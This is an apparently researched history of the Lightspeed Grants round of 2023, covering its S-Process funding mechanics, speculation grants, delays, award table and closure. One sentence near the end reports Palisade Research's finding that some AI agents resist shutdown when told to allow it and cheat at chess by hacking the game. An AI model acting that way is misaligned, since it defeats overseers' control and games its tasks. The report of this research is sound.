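SFF describes its own version of the S-Process a little differently, with evaluators taking turns to recommend money for what each considers the best remaining use. If Mira and Tom took turns of $1,000, Tom would already have paid for the first $20,000 of the tool by the time Mira wanted to support it. Mira would therefore contribute nothing to the tool, and the workshop and the tool would get $70,000 each. With Lightspeed's refunds, Mira has to pay half of that first $20,000, because the software does not account for who paid first.

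Neither version is an obvious choice for a funder in a hurry. A commenter in a later discussion, *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, called the S-Process a strange choice for a programme meant to be fast. The commenter knew of no case where it had been run quickly, and thought something small could easily hold up the whole round. The worry is reasonable because the method compares every project with every other, so one late evaluator or undecided funder can delay hundreds of answers, including those for projects that everyone agrees on.

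On launch day, Habryka had treated the same feature, a single finishing date, as a reason for confidence because it gives everyone involved something to aim for. The date did slip somewhat. Habryka replied to the commenter that the speed was supposed to come mainly from the other track.

### Venture grants for people who could not wait

On the application form, applicants could tick a box to be considered for a "venture grant" and briefly explain why they needed a quick answer. Evaluators with their own budgets would then review the application and could fund it immediately. Ticking the box carried no charge or penalty, but Habryka asked people to tick it only if a faster answer would help them substantially, because money and attention were limited. Applicants could also choose to stay in the main round if they didn't receive a venture grant.

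Lightspeed planned to recruit its own venture evaluators later. For the first round, it was quicker to use the people who already made speculation grants for SFF and let them spend their existing balances on Lightspeed applicants.

SFF had started its programme in 2022 with about 20 volunteer speculators and a combined budget of about $4 million, according to its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. The speculators decide individually, so a grant need not reflect the views of SFF as a whole. Habryka had designed the process and software with Andrew Critch, another speculator.

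The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was among the first to join. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, he told readers that he had $200,000 to give to charitable organisations as he saw fit, ideally to something connected with humanity's survival and flourishing. Applicants only had to leave a comment or send an email with a link and a paragraph about their plans, then answer any questions. About 20 applied. In *Win a $250,000 Scott Aaronson Grant for Advanced Precollege STEM Education!*, he reported dividing the money among groups that teach mathematics and science.

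This process is quick because one enthusiastic person can approve a grant without arranging a meeting or waiting for other evaluators to finish their curves. A speculator who knows the applicant, or has funded similar work before, could decide in an afternoon.

A rejection takes longer than an approval because, when one speculator declines, another might still want to fund the project. An applicant can be sure of a rejection only when all the speculators have declined or time has run out. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* states that a grant could in principle come within a week of the request, but that there is no fixed time for a decision. Lightspeed's 14-day promise added a deadline. In practice, this meant treating two weeks without an offer as a rejection, which helps explain why Habryka expected so many.

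SFF was also running a funding round, and its applicants had to ask for speculation grants by 20 June. Lightspeed and SFF applicants were therefore competing for the same speculators' attention and money in the same few weeks.

### How speculators win or lose budget

Letting one person give away Tallinn's money without asking anyone is risky, so SFF judges the grants afterwards and adjusts each speculator's budget. It records every speculation grant as an "impact future", an entry in its books that it will convert into an addition to the speculator's budget in the next round. The speculator never receives this money personally.

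In SFF's example, a speculator called Alice starts with $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant to the Beta Institute, which leaves her with $150,000. In the next round, the evaluators judge the grant along with everything else. They compare its value with that of the best dollar Tallinn gives in that round, which counts as exactly $1. If the average dollar of Alice's grant did two-thirds as much good as that best dollar, the grant would be worth about $33,000.

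SFF then multiplies this value by a number that is the same for every speculation grant in the round. In the example the multiplier is three, so SFF adds $99,000 to Alice's remaining $150,000, for a total of $249,000. Alice would have stayed at $150,000 if the evaluators had thought the grant worthless, and would have had $300,000 if they had thought every dollar of it as good as the best in the round.

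With a multiplier of three, a $50,000 grant pays for itself when the evaluators value it at about $16,700. Alice can therefore increase her budget with grants that are only a little more than a third as good per dollar as the best one in the round. Tallinn chooses a total for all the speculators' new budgets, and SFF calculates the multiplier by dividing that total by the combined value of their grants.

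Suppose the speculators have given away $1 million and the evaluators value those grants at $500,000. If Tallinn sets the total at $1.5 million, the multiplier is three and the programme grows. If he sets it at $1 million, the multiplier is two and the combined budget stays the same. A grant then has to be worth at least 50 cents on the dollar to pay for itself, which is also the average, so one speculator can gain only if another loses.

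The system rewards speculators who can predict what the next group of evaluators will like, so they have good reason to read applications carefully and to avoid funding friends' projects that would not impress anyone else. It also discourages giving a project more than it can use, since the later dollars will be worth less on the evaluators' curves. An applicant who misses the deadline for the next round is less attractive because the speculator cannot settle the grant in that round.

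But the next round usually comes too soon to tell whether a grant has worked. A speculator who backs a strange project that succeeds three years later gets no credit if the evaluators were unimpressed in the meantime. SFF allows speculators to make such grants anyway, as long as they accept that their budgets may shrink. Aaronson chose to fund mathematics teaching, which suggests that at least some speculators were willing to follow their own priorities.

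The formula also gives no extra credit for funding someone who urgently needs money. Alice gets the same $99,000 whether the Beta Institute would have closed without her grant or could have waited for the round to end. If she wants a bigger budget, her safest choice is a well-known organisation that the evaluators are almost certain to rate highly. An unknown researcher with three weeks of savings left is a much riskier choice, even though a fast grant can help such applicants most. Alice could still fund the researcher, but she would have to do it out of conviction.

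Risky projects pose a further problem, because SFF's description mentions no penalty for a harmful grant beyond the loss of the money spent. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 40% chance that the evaluators will give a $50,000 project the highest rating and a 60% chance that they will judge it harmful and worth nothing. With a multiplier of three, her expected return is $60,000, so the grant looks like a good bet for her budget even though she thinks it will probably be judged harmful. SFF points out that a badly rated grant can damage the reputations of both the speculator and the recipient. That may deter people in a small field where everyone knows each other, but it is a much weaker safeguard than letting evaluators give a grant a negative value.

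For applicants, a speculation grant works like an advance that they never have to pay back. If the Beta Institute has received $50,000 and the evaluators in the next round recommend $80,000, it gets another $30,000. If they recommend only $30,000, it gets nothing more but keeps the $50,000. Beta can therefore hire someone straight away without worrying that the evaluators will later change their minds.

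### How Lightspeed differed from SFF

Lightspeed had the same main donor and speculators as SFF and used similar software. To one early reader, it looked very much like SFF with a shorter wait, and Habryka agreed that it was a kind of spin-off. It was partly meant to give Tallinn and other donors competing ways to distribute their money, and Habryka expected it to differ more from SFF in later rounds.

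Lightspeed's first round differed from SFF's most importantly in its evaluators, none of whom served in SFF's previous or next round. Habryka therefore thought it well worth applying to both. The S-Process needs only one enthusiastic evaluator to fund a project, so a separate group gives an unusual project another chance.

Lightspeed was also open to more people than SFF. SFF made grants to existing charities and to projects hosted by a charity, and directed people without a host institution to a sister programme. SFF's second round of 2023 was its first to accept companies. Lightspeed would consider individuals, who could ask for a salary, as long as their work benefited the public clearly enough to satisfy the American tax authorities. Sending money abroad was sometimes harder. The form included a warning about China and India, and Habryka considered adding Russia after a reader asked about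 it.

The difference in paperwork was large. The *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, a later version of SFF's form for charities, states that applicants may need "several sittings" to collect all the information. It requires an organisation chart, a list of each staff member's earnings, proof of charitable status and a separate long document about the organisation's history and plans. Many of these questions make sense for a charity with twenty employees, but an organisation chart doesn't apply to a researcher who wants six months' salary.

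The timetables also differed. According to the *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023), SFF's concurrent round closed on 27 June and would distribute between $9 million and $21 million by the end of September, about three months after closing. Lightspeed aimed to give answers about one month after closing, but did not say when it would pay. On the quicker track, SFF expected to decide by 25 July on most requests made by 20 June, and to pay most successful applicants by 29 August. Lightspeed promised answers from the same speculators in 14 days.

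SFF waited for Lightspeed's grant amounts before settling its own, and counted them towards the total it thought a project should receive. If SFF's evaluators thought a project should have $100,000 and Lightspeed had already awarded it $60,000, SFF would aim to add $40,000. Applying to both programmes therefore gave people a second chance of a grant, but did not entitle them to full funding from each for the same work.

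This prevented waste, but it also made the competition between the two programmes hard to judge. Lightspeed chose first among the projects that applied to both, so SFF's grants depended partly on Lightspeed's decisions. The two also used different evaluators, so a donor who preferred one set of grants could not tell whether the method or the evaluators had made the difference. A fairer test would have had both groups assess the same applications without knowing each other's decisions, then compared their choices.

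## Six hundred requests and the missed dates, July to autumn 2023

Lightspeed received about 600 applications in the 30 days it was open. The LTFF would have taken nearly seven months to receive that many at its early-2023 rate. Lightspeed's evaluators, of whom there were about five, had a month to assess them. If they divided the applications evenly, each would have had to assess four a day, including weekends. An evaluator who wanted to read every application would have had to read 20 a day.

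### Thirty times the budget

Applicants' main requests totaled about $150 million, and they said they could use up to about $350 million. Lightspeed had announced a budget of $5 million. One applicant, who received a rejection email with these figures, calculated that Lightspeed could fund only about 3% of applications.

That is the share of the money, and the share of applicants funded depends on the size of the grants. The average request was $250,000, pulled up by some requests that were much larger than typical. With $5 million, Lightspeed could fund about 3% of applicants by making 20 grants of $250,000, or a sixth of them by making 100 grants of $50,000.

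Most of the requests would have failed even with plenty of money. Habryka thought $15 million to $20 million of them met the funding bar he had used at SFF and the LTFF, and that with more time he might have found another $5 million to $10 million. Even the highest total, $30 million, is a fifth of what people asked for. But he expected Lightspeed to give away between $5 million and $10 million, which would leave at least half, and perhaps as much as five-sixths, of what he thought worth funding without a grant. These were one person's estimates, and Habryka had a reason to stress the shortage because he was looking for donors.

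He gave these estimates in response to *a plea for more funding shortfall transparency*, in which an alignment researcher asked funders to post short, regular updates on how much money they had. The researcher had spent about six months asking people about the state of the field, and none of them had plainly said it was short of money. The researcher expected a grant and started a project before the funder had decided, but it fell through. The researcher would have chosen differently with the information funders already had privately.

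Habryka's estimate of how much of the requested money was for good projects was probably more useful to applicants than the total requested. An applicant who knew only that people had asked for $150 million and that $5 million was available might reasonably give up. If they also knew that about $20 million of the requests were good enough, and that the funder might pay for a quarter to a half of those, they could see that a strong project had a fair chance. But Lightspeed could give these figures only after applications had closed, too late to help anyone decide whether to apply.

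Manifund responded to the same appeal by saying it had received 60 requests in the past month and committed $670,000. Lightspeed had ten times as many requests to read and had promised to answer them all by about the same day.

### The dates Lightspeed set, and what happened

| Date in 2023 | What Lightspeed had promised or planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Last replies due on the 14-day track | At least one urgent applicant had heard within a week of applying |
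| 29 July | No date set | Lightspeed ended the 14-day track and gave new dates for the main round |
| 6 August | Answers to everyone | Most unsuccessful applicants heard at about this time, while successful ones kept waiting |
| 14 August | Revised date for final decisions | Habryka's estimates of the delay point to about 20 to 24 August |
| End of August | Payment | One person with an early yes had no money after two months |

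More than 200 people, about a third of all applicants, had asked for a venture grant while staying in the main round. On 29 July Lightspeed emailed all of them to say that the time for venture grants was over and any money would now come through the main round, according to an applicant who later quoted the email under *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*. Lightspeed expected to send final decisions on 14 August and the money by the end of the month.

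By 29 July, people who applied on the first day had waited 52 days, and those who applied on the last day had waited 23. The email also moved the main date from 6 August to 14 August, with eight days' notice. Some applicants may have expected this, since the form that Chen filled in had already mentioned mid-August.

The applicant who quoted the email had proposed a wastewater surveillance project in Nigeria. Several months later, they had heard nothing more and were unsure whether they had been rejected or overlooked. Habryka checked and found that an email Lightspeed sent on 8 August had bounced. It was probably one of a large batch of rejections, because Habryka said at the time that the vast majority of applicants had received a negative answer on schedule.

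Lightspeed had a partial safeguard against this kind of failure. Its confirmation email included a link for checking an application's status. But applicants could see who else had access to the system, so Habryka started approving each person's access by hand to protect their privacy. Applicants who had not asked for access had to rely on email.

The clearest failure was slow payment. One person asked for a fast answer and got it within a week, but wrote publicly two months later that the cheque had still not arrived. They could manage without it, but noted that others might have planned around the money. Habryka said he was sad about the delay and offered to advance money to anyone with a venture grant who needed it.

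### Why the dates slipped

The same applicant asked what Lightspeed would have needed to do differently, and guessed that the number of applications was the problem. They saw drawbacks to all the usual remedies. A cap on applications might shut out good projects, and spending less time on each would favour people whose work was familiar or easy to explain. Finding more evaluators would be difficult because good ones are scarce and most have other valuable work to do.

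Habryka replied that the main bottleneck was the funders, who still had to decide how much to give and which evaluators to trust with it. He had allowed about a week for this and now thought it would take three. He had no quick way to reach Tallinn, whose time was valuable and who he thought had been busy with several last-minute opportunities.

The evaluation process had made Habryka confident of the August date, but the longest delay came after it, in a step that depended on a donor whose schedule Lightspeed did not control.

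The volume of applications also led Habryka to make administrative mistakes, and evaluators had to redo some of their numbers and assess a few more applications. He thought this would have delayed decisions by about four days even if the funders had decided on schedule. The funders' two extra weeks would move the decisions from 6 August to 20 August, and the four days would move them to 24 August. This is an estimate, because some of the corrections may have happened while the funders were deliberating.

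Lightspeed also had not finished the legal and financial arrangements for paying venture grants, so one person could approve a grant in an afternoon but the money could not yet be sent. Habryka expected to be able to pay reliably within one or two days once the arrangements were in place. Fast Grants had avoided this problem by using an existing programme's systems.

Lightspeed was still quick for a round that used the S-Process. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says its S-Process rounds generally take six to eight months from launch to recommendations. If Lightspeed sent its decisions by 24 August, it took eleven weeks.

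### Why successful applicants had to wait longest

In the earlier example, Mira and Tom had $100,000 each, and the workshop got $60,000 and the software tool $80,000. If the funders cut both budgets to $50,000, the podcast still gets its $60,000, because both evaluators put it first. The workshop and the tool get $20,000 each from the remaining $40,000.

Until the funders decide, the workshop doesn't know whether to expect $20,000 or $60,000. A late evaluator causes similar uncertainty. If a third person with a large enough budget also puts the podcast first, each of the three pays $20,000 instead of $30,000, and Mira and Tom each have $10,000 more to spend on something else. A project near the cut-off therefore has to wait until the slowest evaluator has finished and the last funder has decided.

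Applicants ranked at the very top or bottom can learn their likely outcome early. Lightspeed could reject most applicants before the funders had finished, because no likely budget would have been large enough to fund them. Habryka also offered to tell individual applicants how likely they were to get money, and for some he put the chance at 95% or more. That estimate would help someone decide whether to turn down a job, though it was not a guarantee of funding.

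Even the early rejections relied on a guess about the budget, and Lightspeed reversed some of them after it received more money. This helped applicants who could still do their projects, but those who had taken the rejection as final might already have started another job.

Lightspeed could have approved some grants sooner if its funders had guaranteed a minimum amount. With $3 million guaranteed, for example, it could have approved every project it would fund with that amount as soon as the evaluators finished, and asked only the other applicants to wait. But its donors were free to withdraw completely.

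In a 2026 conversation with Chen, Habryka defended letting the funders go last. He said it lets them check for evaluators who rank a good project low because they expect someone else to fund it. This is useful, and going last also lowers the risk for new donors, but applicants have to wait longer.

### What Habryka remembered later

JJ Hepburn, who had shut down the organisation AI Safety Support, later started a discussion about funding on the EA Forum. Habryka replied that Lightspeed had "generally stayed within our communicated timelines, or only mildly extended them". He remembered that everyone had heard within two weeks whether they would get a quick grant, and thought the main decisions had come at the deadline, or perhaps a week or two later because of "a small hiccup".

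For the main round, this is close to what he said in 2023. A delay of 14 to 18 days is at or slightly beyond the upper end of "a week or two". How mild that was for an applicant depends on whether they still had savings.

Habryka's memory of the quick track is harder to reconcile with the 29 July email, in which Lightspeed told more than 200 people that venture grants had only just ended. They had all applied at least 23 days earlier. Lightspeed may have answered some of them earlier, or Habryka may have counted two weeks without an offer as a rejection. Applicants could reasonably have thought at that point that an offer might still come.

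Habryka's later account also covers only decisions. By that measure, the person who was approved within a week counts as a success, even though they were still waiting for the money two months later.

Hepburn remembered the decisions taking much longer than expected, but thought Lightspeed had still been fairly quick and had handled the delay very well. Applicants had a clear date at the start, which Hepburn considered much better than the vague expectations other funders set. Hepburn gave this praise despite disliking the name "Lightspeed" and having called the S-Process a strange choice for a fast programme.

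### Whether a reliable date matters more than a quick one

Hepburn believes certainty matters more to applicants than speed. In Hepburn's example, expecting an answer in 30 days and getting it in 35 is worse than expecting it in 90 and getting it in 85. After the date passes, the applicant doesn't know whether the answer will come tomorrow or in another month, or whether a reminder would annoy the person deciding on their salary.

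A funder's average response time doesn't help applicants much. If the median is 30 days, an applicant still waiting on day 35 can't be sure that the answer is late. Hepburn compares this to a taxi app that shows the average wait worldwide over the past year instead of the driver's location on a map.

Hepburn had run out of funding while waiting for a decision, and by then even a yes would not have kept the project going beyond that grant. Other people told Hepburn privately that they had received grants but found the experience so unpleasant that they never applied again. Some left the field. People with bad experiences were more likely to get in touch after Hepburn's announcement, so these accounts can't show how common the problem was. They do suggest a problem that funders can easily miss, because people who decide not to reapply don't appear in rejection figures.

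The example of 35 and 85 days is less convincing. The researcher from the beginning of this history has a grant of $5,000 a month that ends on 30 June, and applies for a renewal on 1 May. If the decision takes 35 days and payment another four weeks, the money arrives on 3 July. An 85-day decision would delay it to 22 August, and the researcher would lose more than seven weeks' pay.

With a funder that reliably takes 90 days, the researcher would have to apply by 4 March to be paid by the end of June. Five days of worry seems minor compared with having to apply that early. Hepburn's argument is much stronger when the delay has no obvious end, as happened to the LTFF applicant who heard nothing for four months.

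Hepburn proposes a grant round in which applications and donations open on the same day and both close on day 90. The funder then knows exactly how much money it has and which projects are competing for it, so it has no reason to hold back approval in the hope of more donations, or to reject someone in case a better application arrives later. Hepburn also says the funder should promise decisions by a date that is "embarrassingly achievable" and publish at the end how much applicants requested and how much it granted.

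Lightspeed closed applications on 6 July, but its funders could still change their contributions in August. Fixing the contributions as well would have removed most of the step that Habryka blamed for the delay. But new donors would have had to commit before seeing any evaluations, and the late money that reversed some rejections would have had to wait for another round.

Others in the discussion liked fixed rounds for simpler reasons. People who procrastinate may never apply without a deadline, and rejected applicants know when they can reapply. Rejection is also easier to accept when applicants can compare their project with those funded in the same round, rather than with a grant from a year earlier, when the funding bar may have been lower.

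A grantmaker objected that a meaningful fraction of their most valuable grants needed a very quick answer. Applications also vary greatly in how long they take to assess. A funder that judges them all together delays the easy ones needlessly, and may have to reject promising ones that it can't investigate by the deadline.

Hepburn accepted that some projects need money quickly but thought separate funds should serve them. When one fund handles everything through one form, its stated response time has to cover both a $5,000 emergency and a complicated new organisation, so neither applicant learns much from it. Separate funds are a reasonable answer if they exist, but in 2023 an individual who missed a round had few other places to apply. Lightspeed had tried to address this by running a quick track alongside its fixed round.

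Habryka's later platform, Lightcone Commons, accepts applications at any time but judges them in rounds every three months. For the first round, in 2026, he allowed two months between the closing date and the recommendations, compared with one month for Lightspeed. Funders who lock in their grants but don't send the money within two months can never take part again.

A reader complained that applicants would wait two to five months. The announced dates support this, since someone who applied just after the 22 August deadline would hear around 22 January. If applications arrived evenly through the year, the average wait would be three and a half months. Habryka replied in the comments on *Lightcone Commons* that the average wait in later rounds would be closer to two months, because only the first needed a fixed set of applications. He hoped to move to monthly rounds eventually, with decisions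 in two to three weeks.

### Paying people while they wait

The applicant with the missing cheque agreed that reliability mattered more than speed, but doubted that part-time grantmakers with demanding jobs could be reliable. They suggested paying grantmakers more. The reply was that EA Funds already offered about $60 an hour and that pay was not what limited how much time people gave. Higher pay would not have helped Lightspeed much, since it was mainly waiting for funders.

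If funders could not move faster, the applicant wanted them to plan for delays instead of hoping the next year would be different. They could make grants large enough for people to save for gaps in funding. They could also treat long-term recipients more like employees, with regular feedback and rolling payments. The most practical suggestion was a standing system of bridge loans, which a charity could run for free or fund by charging grantmakers a reasonable fee.

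Loans work best for researchers whose grants have already been approved. If one of them borrows $10,000 to cover two months, the lender gets it back when the grant arrives and risks very little. For someone still waiting for a decision, the risk depends on their chances. If the researcher has to repay only after getting a grant, the expected loss on a $10,000 loan is $500 for someone with a 95% chance and $9,000 for someone with a 10% chance. The loan in the second case is effectively a grant.

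The lender also needs to be able to pay when the funder can't. An advance from an organisation that is still setting up its payments would be delayed in the same way as the grant.

Habryka liked the idea and said that venture grants were partly an attempt to do the same thing. *Lightcone Commons* extends the idea. A person with a budget for quick grants can give a project $10,000 immediately, and if the next round awards the project money, the first $10,000 of the award refills that person's budget. If the round awards nothing, the budget stays smaller, although funders can choose to repay part of the $10,000 if the project came close to being funded.

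## Where the $9.6 million went

Lightspeed never published its own list of grants. The public record is a table in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (2023) announcement of its own round that autumn, which has a separate column for Lightspeed. The 95 awards in that column add up to $9,623,415, almost double the $5 million Lightspeed had advertised and slightly more than the $9.16 million SFF's own evaluators recommended.

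The column credits all of this money to Tallinn, but the announcement calls him the largest funder of the Lightspeed round, which implies there were others. It gives no names or amounts for them. Habryka later put the total at around $10 million, so other donors may have added a few hundred thousand dollars, or he may have been rounding. Either way, there is little sign of the new donors Lightspeed had hoped to attract.

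### How many applicants got money

The 3% that one rejected applicant calculated was a share of the money requested. Lightspeed made 95 awards from about 600 applications, or roughly 16%. The awards covered 6.4% of the money in applicants' main requests and 2.7% of the $350 million they said they could use.

The 16% is approximate because the number of applications is a round figure and some recipients have more than one award. The Centre for Effective Altruism has three, for different teams, and so does a researcher named Van Nostrand. Combining the obvious duplicates leaves about 88 recipients.

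An award could be much less than the applicant requested. The average award was about $101,000, while the average request was $250,000, and two people received $1,000 each. Individual requests are not public, so outsiders can't tell how many projects were fully funded.

Habryka had estimated that $15 million to $20 million of the requests met his usual funding bar. If all the awards met that bar, Lightspeed paid for about half to two-thirds of what he thought worth funding. That is much better than applicants had expected from the 3% figure.

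The success rate of the 14-day track would be more revealing, but it can't be calculated from the table, which does not separate Lightspeed's venture grants from its other awards. More than 200 people had applied for a venture grant.

### The second tranche

Lightspeed's awards came in two tranches. The first was $5,669,156 for 68 projects, close to the original budget. The second was $3,954,259 and included 27 projects that had received nothing in the first.

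Habryka said Lightspeed reversed some rejections after it got more money. That money was probably the second tranche, though SFF's announcement does not explain or date it. If so, Lightspeed may have reversed as many as 27 rejections, though some of those applicants may still have been waiting for an answer.

These 27 projects received $1.92 million. The rest of the second tranche, about $2.04 million, went to 51 projects that already had a grant. The S-Process allows this because evaluators value each additional dollar separately. The grant to Palisade Research, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems, rose from $195,500 to $401,627. The grant to Epistea, a Czech organisation, rose from $40,000 to $229,000.

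At the other extreme, eight recipients got exactly $1,000 more. Most of the second-tranche amounts are whole thousands, so $1,000 may have been the smallest increment the software allowed. Somebody still had to arrange each payment, and an extra $1,000 for a $15,800 project was probably not worth much of anyone's time.

### Large and small awards

The four largest awards went to:

- Orthogonal, a new organisation doing mathematical research on AI alignment ($493,000)
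- FAR AI, a technical research organisation ($472,577)
- a project listed as "Schnabel AI Safety Litigation" ($404,200)
- Palisade Research ($401,627)

MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, would come first if its two awards counted as one, with $580,118.

The ten largest awards accounted for 37% of the money. The median award was $54,900, larger than the LTFF's average grant but much smaller than the examples Habryka had used to advertise the round.

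The 23 awards under $20,000 totalled only $223,954. Many went to individuals, such as $5,900 for safety research on reinforcement learning and $10,600 for someone to learn alignment skills. Others went to established organisations, including $12,000 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Daniel Filan's podcast, whose application Habryka gave as an example of a good one, received $2,200. The literature review on stimulants whose author had resisted making it sound grander appears to have received $22,500.

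Lightspeed also gave $197,659 to the LTFF, where Habryka evaluated applications. SFF recommended another $564,000 for the fund. Together, the two grants would have covered less than a month of its spending at the time. The announcement does not record which evaluators supported the Lightspeed grant or whether Habryka recused himself. Lightcone got nothing from Lightspeed, though SFF recommended $410,000 for it in the same announcement.

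### What kinds of work Lightspeed funded

The table below assigns the whole of each award to one group, based on the project's name and, for well-known organisations, their main activity. The last row contains projects that work in several areas or have uninformative names.

| Kind of work | Awards | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research | 32 | $4.05 million | 42% |
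| AI law, policy, campaigning and public information | 17 | $1.80 million | 19% |
| Training, events and networks for AI safety | 13 | $1.01 million | 11% |
| Work mainly outside AI | 15 | $0.97 million | 10% |
| Mixed or unclear | 18 | $1.79 million | 19% |

Between 71% and 90% of the money went to AI safety, depending on how much of the last row belongs there. The largest award in that row, $339,900, went to the Israeli organisation ALTER, which works on both AI and biological risks. In its mid-year update, ALTER (2026) reports that discussions about changing Israel's biosecurity rules have mostly stopped because of the war.

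Other people might sort some of the awards differently. Palisade, for example, briefs politicians as well as doing research. Moving it to the second row would change the shares by four percentage points, but technical research would still be the largest group.

Judging by their names, three awards supported campaigns to pause or ban the development of more powerful AI. They totaled $138,900, which was 1.4% of all the money awarded and a little over a third of what the litigation project received.

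As Habryka had expected, some money went outside Lightspeed's main areas, to research on vegan nutrition, a study of war strategy, work on the replication crisis in science, and the biotechnology company Lantern Bioworks. Three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism got the most in this group, $405,000 in total. That money came from the second tranche, as did $76,000 for Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford.

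### Why the recommended and intended amounts differ

Some recipients had already received speculation grants, which SFF counts towards any later award.

Orthogonal's row shows how this worked. Lightspeed awarded it $438,000 in the first tranche and recommended another $55,000 in the second. Orthogonal also had a speculation grant of $275,000, which replaced the $55,000 because it was larger. The intended total was therefore $713,000 ($438,000 plus $275,000). Adding every number in the row would give $768,000, while counting only the Lightspeed column would give $493,000.

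The same thing happened to MATS's main programme, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Wytham Abbey. None of them had an award in the first tranche, so they appear in Lightspeed's column but were not meant to receive any of its money on top of their speculation grants. Across all four rows, speculation grants replaced $450,943 of Lightspeed's recommendations, leaving about $9.17 million in intended Lightspeed grants for 92 projects.

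These are still only the amounts that SFF expected Tallinn to pay. No public list shows what recipients were actually paid, or when.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of its recommendations from all years leaves out some Lightspeed grants, so anyone using it to add up Tallinn's grants will get too low a total. For organisations that Lightspeed funded, its 2023 entries include only the second tranche. The list includes $55,000 for Orthogonal and $23,000 for ALTER, but not the awards to individuals or the $250,000 for the Campaign for Responsible AI, all of which came from the first tranche.

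### The missing details

In 68 of the 95 rows, the columns for the receiving charity and the purpose of the grant contain only "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement". These rows total $4.68 million, almost half of all the money awarded. They are not for the same 68 projects that received money in the first tranche.

No such announcement seems to have followed. When someone asked where to find the list of grants, Habryka replied that Lightspeed should have published its own table, but this had seemed less important once SFF included the awards in its table. He also mentioned a possible retrospective.

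The lack of public descriptions matters most for the larger awards. An outsider can guess what $10,000 for "AI Workshop" paid for, but the $404,200 litigation project has no public description beyond its name, so it isn't clear whom the grantee planned to sue or on what grounds. There may be good reasons to keep a legal strategy private, but ordinary research grants also lack descriptions.

Lightspeed's funders could read the applications and the evaluators' reasoning, but the public got much less information than the LTFF had provided about many of its grants. Outsiders cannot check whether evaluators who had to read so many applications in a month made more mistakes than slower funders.

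### What became of some recipients

Palisade Research has one of the strongest records. Its 2025 research found that some advanced AI agents resist being shut down even when told to allow it, and sometimes cheat at chess by hacking the game's environment. Newspapers and broadcasters covered the results, and Palisade reports that members of Congress have repeatedly cited its work.

Palisade had received no SFF grants before 2023, so early support from Lightspeed may have made a difference. But SFF recommended another $164,000 for it in the same announcement, and $586,000 the following year. Palisade might have survived on that money, perhaps with a smaller team. Even in December 2025, it had only about seven months of funding left and was trying to raise more. SFF was offering to match donations up to $1,133,000.

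FAR AI has grown even more. It secured over $30 million in funding commitments during 2025 and planned to expand from 15 researchers to more than 30, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Lightspeed deserves little credit for this, because SFF had already recommended $3.6 million for FAR AI before the Lightspeed round, and the Lightspeed award added about 13% to that.

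Orthogonal received the largest single award, but its record is much less clear. Its founder, Tamsin Leake, announced the organisation in April 2023, less than two months before Lightspeed opened, according to LessWrong's *Organization Updates*. It was the sort of new project a fast funder might be expected to help. SFF's list includes no grants to Orthogonal after 2023. On its donation page, Leake still describes hopes of hiring researchers and running a fellowship if funding allows, but the page has no results or recent news. Orthogonal may have found other funders, or its research may have failed to convince anyone. Even if the project failed, the grant may have been a reasonable risk, and it would help to know what the evaluators expected Orthogonal to achieve.

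Timaeus, which studies how AI systems develop during training, received $29,400 from Lightspeed. SFF recommended $426,000 for Timaeus at about the same time, so Lightspeed supplied only about 6% of the combined amount. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that some Timaeus researchers joined others from the UK AI Security Institute in June 2026 to start a larger alignment organisation. Clark calls it Sequent, but its founders call it Resolution in Resolution's *Sequent scale and automation*. The founders plan to pursue several theoretical and experimental approaches at once, hoping that success in any one would provide more confidence that very powerful AI will be safe.

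Some much smaller recipients also attracted substantial funding later. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, got $20,000 from Lightspeed. In 2026 SFF recommended almost $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, with Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz as the funders. The engineering company Amodo Design got $41,000 from Lightspeed and more than $1.2 million from SFF's 2024 programme for hardware that could help control the use of AI chips. James Payor, one of the few individual researchers whose funding is easy to trace, received $266,000 in 2023 and further SFF recommendations of about $200,000 in each of 2025 and 2026.

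Later grants are weak evidence that the first one was a good choice, because much of the money came from the same donor through the same method. Tallinn and SFF's evaluators may like the same kinds of projects as Lightspeed's evaluators, whether or not those projects make AI safer. FAR AI's wider group of funders is better evidence of its quality, but most of them had no connection to Lightspeed.

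Showing that a quick decision helped is even harder. Even if Palisade needed the grant to do its work, it might have done equally well if the money had arrived two months later. The table doesn't record when each recipient needed the money or when it arrived.

Lightspeed could get some evidence about the effects of delay by asking applicants behind the 27 projects funded only in the second tranche what they did between the rejection and the later offer. If most carried on with their projects, the delay probably did little harm. If people took other jobs or abandoned parts of their projects, Lightspeed would have a direct measure of the harm done by waiting, at least for applicants near the funding bar.

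## Why there was no second round

Habryka had planned further rounds of Lightspeed, but none followed. He once wrote that Lightcone might soon publish a retrospective, which does not seem to have appeared. He gave his reasons for stopping in scattered comments on the EA Forum and in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a late 2024 appeal for donations. These are his own recollections, and they are not always careful. The appeal, for example, dates Lightspeed to "earlier this year", though it had opened about eighteen months before.

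He gave two main reasons. Lightcone could not find anyone to pay for running another round, and FTX's bankruptcy estate, which collects money for the exchange's creditors, was suing to recover grants Lightcone had received.

### The cost of giving away $9.6 million

Lightcone paid five evaluators $20,000 each. Habryka estimated that the round also took about eight months of staff time, much of it his own. He drew no salary, because he donated more to Lightcone than it would have paid him and a salary would only have increased his taxes. But he thought the organisation should value an extra year of his time at about $700,000.

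If Habryka had done all eight months of work himself, the round would have cost about $567,000 at that price. If colleagues costing $200,000 a year had done half of it, the total would have been $400,000. Habryka himself estimated that Lightcone would need about $500,000 a year to keep running rounds.

Running the round cost about 5% of what Lightspeed distributed. Mercatus kept less than 3% of the Fast Grants money, while fiscal sponsors usually charge 6% to 12% just to receive and pass on a project's money. But Lightspeed's costs depended more on the number of applications than on the size of the budget. If it had given away only the $5 million it first advertised, running the round would have cost 10% of that amount.

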